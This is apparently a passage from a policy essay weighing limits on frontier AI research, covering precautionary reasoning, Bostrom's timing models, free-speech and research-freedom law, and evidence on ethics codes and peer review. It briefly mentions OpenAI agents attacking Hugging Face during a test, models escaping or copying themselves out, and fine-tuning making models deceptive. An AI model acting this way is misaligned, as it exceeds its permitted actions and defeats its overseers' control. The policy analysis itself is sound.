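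*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three grounds for the second principle. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Second, politicians put off precautions that impose burdens now and bring benefits in the distant future. Third, risk, where people can assign probabilities, differs from uncertainty, where they cannot.

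AI fits the first ground well. It fits the second less well than climate change does, because Amodei expects the danger within a year or so and a politician might live to see the benefit of acting. On the third, Sunstein writes in *We simply do not know* that some people appear to regard AI as a case of real uncertainty. The wide range of survey answers partly supports them, but medians between 0.38% and 10% are still more informative than no estimate.

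A common proposal for real uncertainty is the maximin rule, which selects the option with the least bad worst outcome. Lawfare has published an argument that AI is a prime example of a technology to regulate in this way. The rule can be absurdly timid, however. If one option will yield either 7 or 6 and another either 15 or 5, maximin picks the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would therefore use it only under four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

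- nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes;
- the people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could lead to an unacceptable outcome;
- the threat is realistic.

Extinction is unacceptable to nearly everyone, and no estimate of its probability is reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute, among other things, whether the threat is realistic. The second condition, that people care little about gains beyond their present prospects, is the hardest to meet, because a woman dying of cancer may care enormously about what AI could add to hers. A limit lasting a year or two comes closer to meeting it than a permanent ban, since most people would still get the gains later.

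Even if AI met all four conditions, maximin would not favour a licensing law. Maximin compares options by their worst outcomes and ignores probabilities. A licensing law would make extinction less likely without ruling it out, so the worst outcome is the same with or without the law, and maximin ranks the two options equally. The argument in Lawfare avoids this problem by using a different test, which is whether a rule reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk. But somebody then has to judge how much the rule reduces the risk and what would be given up for that reduction.

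### A break-even calculation

As an illustration, if a limit lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 82 million expected lives, since about 8.2 billion people are alive. But Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that some 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lose 6.2 million lives, and a delay of about 13 years would cancel out the lives the limit saves. If AI would prevent all of them, a delay of about 16 months would do so.

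The answer is proportional to the reduction in risk:

| Reduction in the risk of extinction | Expected lives saved | Break-even delay if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | Break-even delay if AI would prevent all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 8.2 million | 16 months | 7 weeks |
| 0.38 points | 31 million | 5 years | 6 months |
| 1 point | 82 million | 13 years | 16 months |
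| 10 points | 820 million | 132 years | 13 years |

The second row shows what a limit would be worth if the superforecasters' median were right and the limit removed the whole risk. The 132 years can't be taken literally, since almost everyone alive today would be dead by then. The calculation also assumes that the limit delays medicine for as long as it delays the danger. A limit that left specialised medical AI alone, as Scher and colleagues' draft does, would cause fewer deaths per year.

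Counting years of life instead of lives usually favours a longer delay. Bostrom puts the average person's remaining life at about 40 years, so 82 million lives are worth about 3.3 billion years. Many of the people who die in any one year are old, so saving them adds fewer years each. If AI gave each person it saved another ten years, the break-even delay would be about 53 years if it prevented a tenth of deaths and about five years if it prevented all of them. But if AI also stopped ageing, everyone who survived to benefit would gain centuries. The years at stake on both sides would then be roughly proportional to the number of lives, and the five-year figure would fall back to about 16 months.

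Counting future generations lengthens the acceptable delay again. Suppose another 10 billion people will be born over the next century if humanity survives, and their lives count equally. Each percentage point of extinction risk then represents 182 million expected deaths or lost future lives, and the break-even delays become about 29 years and three years. Not everyone will accept this step, because a person who is never born does not lose a life in the way a murdered person does.

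### Two papers by Nick Bostrom

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that each second of delay in settling our part of the universe prevents more than ten trillion potential lives, even on his most cautious estimate. He still concluded that avoiding extinction matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while people can delay progress by years or decades. He calculated that for a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total wellbeing, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

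Bostrom added that people who care only about those who already exist, or will exist anyway, have to balance safety against speed, because the living would die of old age during a long delay. His 2026 paper applies this reasoning to existing people, comparing the building of superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart patient who will die without it. He assumes that if superintelligence went well, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once would then give people more expected years of life than never launching, as long as the chance of killing everyone is below about 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is slightly more than the 40 years they would have left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%.

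Most proposals for limits would delay superintelligence rather than ban it permanently, so the results on timing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* matter more. If safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best policy according to the tables in the paper's forum version is to launch at once for a starting risk of 5%, wait eight months for 20%, and wait more than nine years for 50%. If research made no progress, launching immediately would be best in the same model even at 95%, because waiting would gain nothing.

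These waits are too short because Bostrom gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which makes the average remaining life 40 years. The actual death rate is less than 0.8% a year (62 million deaths among 8.2 billion people), because most people are not yet old. His formula for the best waiting time is *t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)], where *p* is the starting risk, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it (0.105 for a reduction of a tenth a year), and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly chances of death before and after a successful launch. With the actual death rate as *m*₀ and everything else unchanged, the wait for a starting risk of 20% grows from eight months to about 11 years. The correct wait is somewhat shorter than that, since the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age.

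A simple break-even calculation gives the same result. The first year of waiting lowers a 20% risk by two percentage points, which saves 164 million expected lives and loses at most 62 million. If the risk is 5%, that year saves only 41 million, so launching at once is best even under the corrected model. At 10%, the highest of the survey medians, the best choice under the model is to wait nearly five years. The surgery comparison can therefore support a limit of several years for someone who accepts the 10% figure, but not for someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38%.

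Several readers on the forum LessWrong criticized *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for counting only the lifespans of existing people, because those people also want their children to live and humanity to go on. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse that view all things considered, but thought it worth working out as one part of a more complex ethics. Another reader objected that superintelligence could lead to outcomes worse than death, such as its owners keeping everyone else in servitude. Others wanted more attention to medical research that could lengthen lives without superintelligence, and Bostrom agreed that progress there would justify waiting longer.

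The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, because a patient decides about his own operation, whereas a few companies would be deciding for everybody. Bostrom reasons that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was 58 when he replied in *Full Speed Ahead*. He called the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" and feared AI would kill him before he reached 65.

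Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. His rough advice is to move quickly until the dangerous system exists and then pause briefly, because researchers will learn most from the system itself. Scher and colleagues think nobody will recognise in time that such a system exists. The people in charge may also gamble too readily. In an earlier paper, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), Binder found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

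### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Bostrom's 2003 reasoning makes almost any precaution look worthwhile. He cautiously estimates that our supercluster of galaxies could hold 10²³ people. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving them is worth 10¹⁴ lives, about 12,000 times the number of people alive today. Critics of such calculations reply that whoever could imagine the largest disaster, however unlikely, would then set policy.

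That is a good reason not to rest policy on astronomical numbers, but the case for limits on AI does not depend on them. The superforecasters' 0.38%, the lowest of the survey medians, is about one chance in 260. Multiplied by the number of people now alive, it comes to 31 million expected deaths. That risk is not tiny, though Narayanan and Kapoor can still object that the estimate rests on judgement alone.

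Even if the danger is large, a particular limit may well reduce it very little. If one university laboratory drops one project, a 5% risk of extinction might fall by less than a billionth. A reduction of one in a million would save 8,200 expected lives. If AI would prevent all deaths, saving that many lives would justify a delay of about 70 minutes. A law covering every company that trains frontier models might plausibly lower the risk by whole percentage points, but a high estimate of the danger doesn't establish that, so the law's supporters have to argue for it separately.

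### Reversing a limit and reversing a disaster

In one sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs only one way. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) gives the example of an oil project that starts five years late and whose owners never get that time back. A patient's death while a limit on AI is in force is also irreversible, so opponents of limits can fairly say that delay does irreversible harm too.

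The more useful sense concerns which choices remain. If a government limits training and then learns that the danger was exaggerated, companies can still build the same models later, but if a model kills everyone, nobody is left to choose. Sunstein compares regulators to an investor who buys land with gold too deep to mine profitably, because mining may become cheaper. He thinks regulators should likewise give up something to stay flexible while they learn, which he calls "act, then learn", as opposed to "wait and learn". This flexibility makes a temporary limit worth more than the break-even calculation suggests, provided that people learn something useful while the limit lasts.

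That condition is hard to apply to AI, because much of the learning comes from training and testing more capable models. A limit that stopped all such work might also stop the research that would show when to lift it. Researchers could still study existing models, but Amodei thought those of 2023 were too weak to teach them much about controlling dangerous ones. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding overregulation in the short term while building up the government's capacity to act. That keeps the option of acting later open with few restrictions now, as long as the warning comes early enough for the government to use it.

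Limits can also become hard to lift. Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium might become permanent without anyone having chosen a permanent ban. Each time the launch date arrived, people might prefer to wait a little longer. The people who decide may never be very old or very ill, so they would lose little by waiting. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but not if a single international body controlled the timing.

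A pause may become more dangerous to end the longer it lasts. If chips and algorithms keep improving while companies are barred from training new models, lifting the pause could release several years of progress at once. Scher and colleagues would restrict chip and algorithm research for related reasons, but this requires a wider ban and more officials to enforce it. Bostrom fears that a strong system of control could push the world towards totalitarian rule.

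These dangers weaken the asymmetry without removing it. The Soviet Union suppressed genetics for many years, and afterwards there were still biologists to take the subject up again. A worldwide dictatorship might last much longer, but people would at least be alive to resist it.

Legislators can reduce the danger of a limit becoming permanent by giving it an expiry date, so that it continues only if they vote to renew it. The Sanders and Casar bill would instead make its ban permanent. The drawback of an expiry date is that a company that expects a limit to lapse in two years can buy chips in the meantime and start training the forbidden model as soon as the limit ends.

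## Whether research can be limited without violating freedom of inquiry

A limit on AI research can do more good than harm and still be wrong, if researchers have a right to the freedom it takes away. Few rights are absolute, so people disagree about how much of an engineer's work this right covers and how strong a reason must be to override it.

### Mill, Kitcher and a dangerous recipe

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of free discussion in *On Liberty* (1859). He gave four reasons for letting people express opinions that almost everyone rejects. The majority may be wrong. Even a false opinion may contain some truth that the majority has missed. People who never have to defend a true belief come to hold it as a prejudice, and eventually forget what it means.

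These reasons would protect a researcher who argues in print that AI is harmless, or that it will kill everyone. They give less protection to one who publishes a way to train a general-purpose model at a tenth of the usual cost. People who want to suppress that paper accept that the method works, and fear it for that reason.

Mill also treated dangerous goods differently from opinions. He opposed a ban on selling poison as long as it had honest uses, but he would have let the state require sellers to record who bought it, how much and for what purpose. A follower of Mill could defend a similar register for large groups of AI chips and still accept all of his argument for free discussion.

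In *Unacceptable Images*, the opening chapter of *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagines research showing that the right mixture of broccoli, bananas and bluefish would explode with more force than the Hiroshima bomb. He thinks even people who want science free of moral and political judgement might admit a duty to stop such research. But they would call the case extreme, because scientists can rarely predict the consequences of their results. A better method for training AI is a less clear-cut case than the recipe, because it has many good uses and experts disagree about whether it also has a terrible one.

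Later in the book, Kitcher uses Mill's values to argue against an unlimited right to inquire. His example is research into whether some group, such as women or an ethnic minority, is naturally less suited to certain jobs. Suppose the evidence will probably be indecisive, and a careful reader would give the claim a probability of about 50%. Because of old prejudices, most people will treat it as near proof. The group will then lose respect and public support, while a result in its favour would change little. Mill valued free discussion because it helps people decide how to live, and this research would leave some people less able to do so. Kitcher concludes that "there can be no right to free inquiry" where inquiry unfairly adds to the burden on people who are already disadvantaged.

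Kitcher's limit applies to research that harms the disadvantaged, so it is narrower than a rule against all harmful research. An AI system that killed everyone would not single out the disadvantaged, though it may still be unfair for a few companies to impose that risk on billions of people. Kitcher would also have scientists abandon a project only when its bad consequences are clear. An AI researcher can say that the consequences of AI are unclear, since experts disagree widely about the risk. A supporter of a ban can answer that Kitcher judges research by its expected consequences, and that even a small chance of extinction could outweigh the benefits.

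Kitcher opposes a legal ban even on research he thinks nobody should do. If a government banned studies of race and intelligence, many people would assume it was hiding an unwelcome truth, and the prejudice would grow. He doubts withdrawing public money would work any better. Kitcher's objection has less force against limits on AI, because the danger does not come from what people believe. A ban might convince people that a training method is powerful, but somebody would still have to use it before it did any harm.

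### Publishing an idea or running a hazardous plant

A published idea can do harm only through people who read it and act on it, whereas a chemical plant can poison a town by accident. Training a large model resembles both because it is an experiment that also produces a working machine. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, without any reader or customer deciding to act.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, compare AI development with nuclear power. An American company needs permission to build a reactor and permission to run it, and the reactor must have features that prevent accidents. The equivalents for AI would be keeping the computers off the internet and preventing anyone, including the model itself, from copying the model out. Physicists learn from reactors too, but they can study and teach reactor physics without a licence to run a reactor.

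The comparison to running a plant supports permits only for training runs that could plausibly produce something dangerous, not for a student training a small model on a laptop. It also fits releasing a model less well than training one, because putting a model's files on the internet looks like publishing a book. But anyone who downloads the model gets a working machine rather than a description of one.

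### Encryption software as speech

American courts have already had to separate descriptions from machines in disputes over encryption and the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech. From 1954 the government classed encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. The rules also restricted teaching, because explaining the technical details to a foreign student could count as an export. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a textbook containing encryption code but not of a disk containing the same code.

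Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. The government told him he needed a licence. He sued, arguing that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a rule or order that stops speech before it happens. A district court agreed with him in 1996, and so did a panel of appeal judges in 1999. The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to explain their ideas to one another.

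The *Bernstein* opinion binds no court, because the appeal court withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its export rules before they did. The panel had also stressed that it was not protecting all software. In 2000 another appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should also consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. Mark and Scher list later cases in which courts let the government restrict software because of its function, including a program that simulates a nuclear reactor and files for making untraceable guns.

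Mark and Scher infer from these cases that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Engineers write training algorithms in a readable programming language, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses. Nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one, and the weights instruct a computer rather than inform a person. Mark and Scher liken weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and write that the appeal judges in *Bernstein* refused to protect object code. But the judges left that question open, because Snuffle's publication did not involve object code. Precedent therefore supports the argument about weights less than Mark and Scher claim, though their reasoning may still persuade a court.

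They also compare a model to a skyscraper. Architects and engineers use a skyscraper's plans to convey ideas to each other, but a city can still regulate its lift shafts and fire exits. A critic could reply that a skyscraper's fire exits are separate from its beauty, whereas a language model's function is to produce text. Researchers can also study weights to learn how models work, so publishing weights has some scientific value even if nobody reads them like an essay.

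Mark, of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Scher, of MIRI, favour limits on dangerous AI. The law professor Eugene Volokh puts more weight on free speech, and has argued that the First Amendment limits even AI companies' liability for their models' output. He points out that the Supreme Court has protected the writings of foreign propagandists and dead people because the audience has a right to receive them. On that reasoning, a court might protect a model's answers without deciding whether a machine can speak. Mark and Scher accept that people who use a model to express themselves probably have this protection. But a right to read newspapers does not exempt a printing works from fire regulations, and a right to read a model's answers would likewise not obviously give a company the right to train any model it likes.

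### The magazine and the hydrogen bomb

A government might prefer to keep dangerous methods secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The draft agreement by Scher and his MIRI colleagues would similarly forbid publication of restricted AI research.

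Only one court has directly considered whether the born-secret rule violates the First Amendment. In 1979 a small political magazine, *The Progressive*, planned to print an article by Howard Morland called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". Morland had worked out the design from interviews and public sources. A district judge in Wisconsin ordered the magazine not to publish. He conceded that nobody could use the article to build a hydrogen bomb at home, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner, and that a nuclear war would end free speech.

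No higher court decided whether the judge was right, and his ruling does not bind other courts. Another newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information, the government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article. *United States v. The Progressive* shows that one judge was willing to stop publication to prevent a catastrophe, but that his order failed to keep the information secret.

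The US government must usually pass a very hard test to block publication. In 1971 it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court refused to allow it. Justice Potter Stewart asked whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country or its people. Mark and Scher expect courts to apply this standard to a law that classifies AI research.

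Suppose a professor wants to publish a cheaper way to train general-purpose models. If the method eventually led to human extinction, the damage would be irreparable, but it would hardly be direct or immediate, because other people would first have to train a model, and the model would have to escape their control. The government had seen what nuclear weapons do before it went to court against *The Progressive*. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that there had been no comparable demonstration for AI. The attack on Hugging Face came later, but it did no irreparable harm. Signing the draft agreement would not solve this problem, because American courts do not let a treaty override constitutional rights.

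Morland later also argued that because the born-secret rule covers the use of nuclear weapons as well as their manufacture, it prevents free speech about the only area of policy that has ever put the nation's survival at risk. Secrecy about AI could have the same effect. If officials classified the evidence that a training method was dangerous, voters could not judge whether the danger justified the restrictions, and outside researchers could not check the officials' work.

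### Why a licence is easier to defend than secrecy

Requiring a licence to release a model leaves the engineer free to describe how it works, and Mark and Scher think courts would judge this requirement more leniently. How much more leniently depends on whether officials examine the content of the model's output. Testing whether the model will give instructions for making a biological weapon probably counts as a content-based restriction, while testing whether it can break out of its computer system is easier to present as a rule about conduct.

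| Rule | What the government would have to show |
|---|---|
| Ban on publishing a research method | Publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage |
| Licence that depends on what a model says | The interest is compelling and the rule is narrowly tailored to it |
| Licence that does not depend on what a model says | The interest is important and the rule is substantially related to it |

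A licence based on content would also need safeguards against arbitrary refusals. Mark and Scher list clear standards, prompt decisions, a right to go to court, and a burden on the government to justify each refusal. That burden conflicts with their own wish to make developers prove a model safe before release, the strong form of the precautionary principle. If the First Amendment protects a release and officials judge it by content, the government may instead have to prove that the model is dangerous.

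The best precedent for Mark and Scher's view comes from terrorism law. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups any training, even in how to settle conflicts peacefully, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack. Mark and Scher think judges would accept a similar argument about a model that helps people make biological weapons, but that some might find loss of control too abstract. That is a problem for prohibitionists, who worry most about loss of control. Mark and Scher also warn that a moratorium on development would be closer to a ban on publication than a licensing requirement would be, so courts could apply a stricter test to a bill like Sanders and Casar's than to one that licenses releases.

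Even a neutral safety test may affect what models say. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure computer code can make it malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. Training a model to pass a government test might likewise change its answers on politics, even if no official intended that. Mark and Scher hope that a better understanding of models will reduce such side effects. Until then, a company whose model failed a test could plausibly complain of censorship as well as lost sales.

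### Freedom of research in Europe

European law protects research by name but gives governments more room to limit it. Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights states that scientific research "shall be free of constraint". Another article permits limits on Charter rights if the limits are set out in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and are necessary and proportionate to an aim of general interest. An EU rule that required a permit for the largest training runs might meet these conditions, especially if researchers could get a permit quickly. A ban on teaching a method that students could work out with pen and paper would be harder to justify.

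A study for the European Commission, summarised in SwissCore's *Freedom of scientific research in Europe*, found that half of the countries examined protect scientific freedom in their constitutions. Several countries let the government intervene for reasons such as national security or public health.

Germany has some of the strongest legal protection for research. Article 5 of its constitution, the Basic Law, declares research free and, unlike the clause on ordinary speech, lists no permitted limits. The state may restrict research only to protect something else the constitution protects, such as human life. Even so, in 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops, including rules that affected field research. It reasoned that legislators had a special duty of care because scientists had not yet settled the crops' long-term effects. A German government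 could make the same argument for AI without showing that a disaster was imminent.

The EU's AI Act has two exemptions for research. One covers systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development of any system before it goes on the market or into use, but not tests in real-world conditions.

If a university group trains a model to control a robot that lifts patients, and uses it only for experiments in its own laboratory, the Act does not apply. If a hospital then starts using the robot on its wards, the exemption ends because the purpose is no longer solely research, even if the group charges nothing and keeps collecting data for a paper. A company that builds the same robot to sell can also develop it in the laboratory outside the Act, but the Act applies once the company tests the prototype in patients'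 homes, even if it hasn't sold any.

The exemptions depend on an experiment's purpose and where the testing happens, so they are a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A small robot in a hospital falls under the Act, but a frontier model that its maker never releases may not, even if the model attacks outsiders during a laboratory test.

To strengthen researchers' rights further, the European Commission proposed a European Research Area Act on 2 December 2026. Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune un Act privind Spațiul European de Cercetare* describes it as the Commission's first proposal for binding rules to protect the freedom to research, publish and communicate. The European Parliament had asked for a separate law on the subject in a March 2026 resolution, *Upcoming European Research Area (ERA) Act* (2026). According to EU-LIFE's *ERA Act proposal* (2026), the Commission instead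 put the safeguards into the main act, and the Parliament and the member states must now agree on the text.

Maassen and Palmowski (2026), in *The EU's ERA Act will protect research freedom*, write that the act would let researchers choose their own questions and methods, draw conclusions that the authorities dislike, and decide when and how to publish, subject to lawful agreements with funders. Public authorities could not require political or ideological approval for research questions. The act would not entitle anyone to funding, so a research council could still refuse to pay for work on more capable AI models.

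Whether a permit for a large training run would violate such a law depends on what counts as ideological approval. A safety inspector who checks a laboratory's security is not judging anyone's politics. But Narayanan and Kapoor consider the belief that AI could be catastrophic controversial, and a researcher who agreed with them could argue that refusing a permit because of that belief was ideological. The right to choose when to publish would conflict more directly with the MIRI draft's ban on publishing restricted methods.

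### Two engineers with the same method

If a university researcher and a company engineer independently discovered the same cheap training method, their discoveries would be equally dangerous, but their claims to freedom of inquiry might differ.

The university researcher wants to publish. Mill's arguments support her, because publishing lets other people test her results and correct her mistakes. American courts also have a long record of protecting academic freedom, and Bernstein won partly because he was using code to explain an idea to other scholars. The engineer's employer probably wants to keep the method secret and use it to build a better product. In that case the company isn't contributing to any discussion, so it has a weaker claim to freedom of speech, and its objection to a restriction is mostly about lost business. If the engineer wants to publish and the company forbids it,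 his employer, rather than the state, threatens his freedom of inquiry.

The Research Area Act would widen this gap. According to ABC Color's Spanish-language report *Bruselas propone blindar la libertad científica* (2026), the act would give public-sector researchers rights to choose their questions and publish their results, which they could invoke in national courts. The German constitution gives company engineers more protection, because it covers anyone who seriously and methodically seeks the truth, regardless of who employs them. But that protection applies only to research, and selling the resulting robot counts as ordinary business.

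A university researcher has no better claim than a company researcher to run a dangerous experiment. If both train a frontier model with the same method, their models are equally likely to escape, which is why Mark and Scher want approval rules to cover universities as well as companies. If universities were exempt, a company could also evade the rules by paying a university to do the training and then licensing the result.

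## Whether codes and research norms change what engineers do

Engineers accept professional codes voluntarily, so courts rarely have to weigh a code against freedom of inquiry. Advocates of self-restraint therefore avoid most of the constitutional problems that legislators face. They still have to show that engineers build different things when they have a code or when their colleagues expect restraint.

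### Two trials of the ACM code

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) affects decisions. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience, and asked them to imagine starting work as a lead developer at a fictional company. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version and could open the full text. Participants then chose between two actions, or answered "unsure", in 11 situations involving matters such as users' data and honesty to customers.

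The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an emissions test. The answers about writing such software were:

| Group | Would write it | Unsure | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students shown the code | 5 | 1 | 23 |
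| Students not shown it | 7 | 3 | 24 |
| Professionals shown the code | 21 | 1 | 27 |
| Professionals not shown it | 21 | 3 | 32 |

Forty percent of the professionals were willing to cheat the test, and those who had seen the code were no less willing than those who had not.

The experiment recorded what people said they would do, not what they did. The comparison group had also read that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what the ACM's text added to that message. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of 25 percentage points or more on a single question, so McNamara and colleagues would probably have missed the effect if the code had changed the mind of one developer in ten.

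In a newer trial, *Codes of ethics in IT*, Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 225 IT students and professionals to see a multimedia version of the ACM code or not. They found no measurable effect on participants' answers to ethical dilemmas. They describe seeing the code in this form as passive exposure and suggest testing more active forms. Since two trials have now had the same result, merely reading the code is unlikely to have a large effect.

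Knowing about a real scandal may work better. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case afterwards would have written the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would have. The study did not assign students to learn about the case, so those who follow such news may simply be more scrupulous. McNamara and colleagues suggest helping developers see how their own decisions resemble notorious cases. The Volkswagen case also shows the limits of private scruples, since engineers there raised objections with their managers but did not tell the authorities.

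One explanation for the weak results is that codes are too general. Jan Gogoll and colleagues argue, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that codes can barely guide the decisions software developers face. Another explanation is that a code does little unless an employer supports it, and the ACM can expel members but does not run the companies they work for. *Does ACM's Code* cites several older business studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and a few in which a code made no such difference. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, a dissertation that pools such studies, credits enforcement and support from top management as well as the codes themselves. *Toward Effective Codes* (2011) likewise looks beyond a code's existence to its content, the way the company communicates it and the support of managers.

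### Impact statements and ethics flags

Researchers need conferences to publish their papers, which gives conferences a kind of power over them that professional societies lack. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, began to require every paper to include a statement on the work's possible good and bad effects on society. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed all 1,898 papers accepted that year. The average statement was 169 words long. About 10% of papers in effect opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable", which the organisers allowed for very theoretical work. The statements also tended to discuss benefits more than harms.

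The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had already begun offering access to the model that summer, so even a very thorough statement could accompany a decision to go ahead.

Reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but they could flag it for ethical concerns. The organisers sent flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the advisers received 13 papers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data. In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, after authors asked for more guidance and flexibility. Ashurst and colleagues think one year with little guidance was too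 short to judge what such statements could achieve, and found that some authors had used theirs to examine ethical problems carefully.

There is better evidence on what flags do to the research itself. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, studied ICLR, a conference that publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. They found 2,498 flagged submissions, of which 1,857 had been unsuccessful or withdrawn, and traced 446 of these to a later public version. They then checked whether the authors had changed the part of the work that worried the reviewer:

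- in 217 cases, nothing relevant had changed;
- in 153, the authors had mainly changed how they described the work;
- in 76 (17%), they had changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing people's names from data, obtaining consent or adding safety tests.

Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version. New reviewers might not know that anybody had objected. Nishi and colleagues invited 25 researchers to an interview, and only three agreed. One of them described peer review as "mostly to filter out papers".

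The 17% could understate or overstate the flags' influence. It leaves out authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, and papers that ICLR accepted after their authors made changes. But some of the 76 may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons. The flags also concerned issues like privacy, discrimination and harmful applications, so they are weak evidence of how researchers would respond to a warning about loss of control.

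Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier flags confidentially when they resubmit, and conferences to hold a first ethics review before the experiments. The early review matters more for dangerous AI systems, because when the experiment itself is the hazard, as in the attack on Hugging Face, reviewing the finished paper is too late to prevent harm.

### Stanford's condition for funding

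Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI made ethics review a condition of its grants, so that the review takes place at the start of a project. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the process. (Michael Bernstein, a Stanford computer scientist, is not the Daniel Bernstein of the encryption case.) Applicants state the risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. After the institute chooses the proposals it would like to fund, at least two professors from different fields read each one. They can approve it, ask for changes or, as a last resort, recommend that the institute refuse the money.

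In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, sent 16 back for further work and eventually supported all of them. A team developing AI tutors had to explain how its system would avoid replacing teachers, and it promised to design the software for classrooms with a teacher present. Another team wanted to measure people's stress at work, and the panel worried that employers or repressive governments would misuse the sensor. The researchers promised to explain the sensor's privacy protections in every paper they published. The tutoring team's promise constrains its design, but describing the privacy protections in papers would not stop anyone else from building a sensor without them.

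Researchers from 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58% thought it had influenced their project's design. *Ethics and society review*, a later version of the study, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for this figure. The researchers were judging their own projects, and Bernstein and colleagues did not measure their attitudes beforehand. A few had applied because of the review. The 58% is far above the 17% of flagged ICLR papers that changed. A plausible reason is that this review took place earlier, but the two numbers measure different things.

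Stanford HAI still runs the scheme, asking for a one-page ethics statement with applications for grants of up to $75,000 (*2026 Seed Grants*). That sum is too small to influence a company training a frontier model. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could require a similar review before giving their own researchers something they need, such as interns or permanent posts. Computing power might be a better choice, since nobody can train a large model without it. In either case, though, the reviewers would work for the company whose projects they were reviewing.

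### Holding back GPT-2

OpenAI tried a different norm in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 but published only the smallest of four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the second version in May, the third in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. In the meantime, it let four outside organisations study the risks.

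Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reported "minimal evidence of misuse" of GPT-2. They had watched online forums where people discussed misusing the model, and saw no sign that those people had the skill to do much. They admitted that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. The finding does not show whether it was necessary to delay GPT-2's release, because the model may have been too weak to do much harm, or the delay may have given people time to prepare.

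Other developers copied OpenAI's caution. A group at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released its own text generator in stages, and the company Hugging Face kept some models private. A student in Munich who had reproduced GPT-2 decided not to publish his version after talking to other researchers. But one unpersuaded group was enough to put a comparable model on the internet. Students at Brown University published one, partly to prove that they could.

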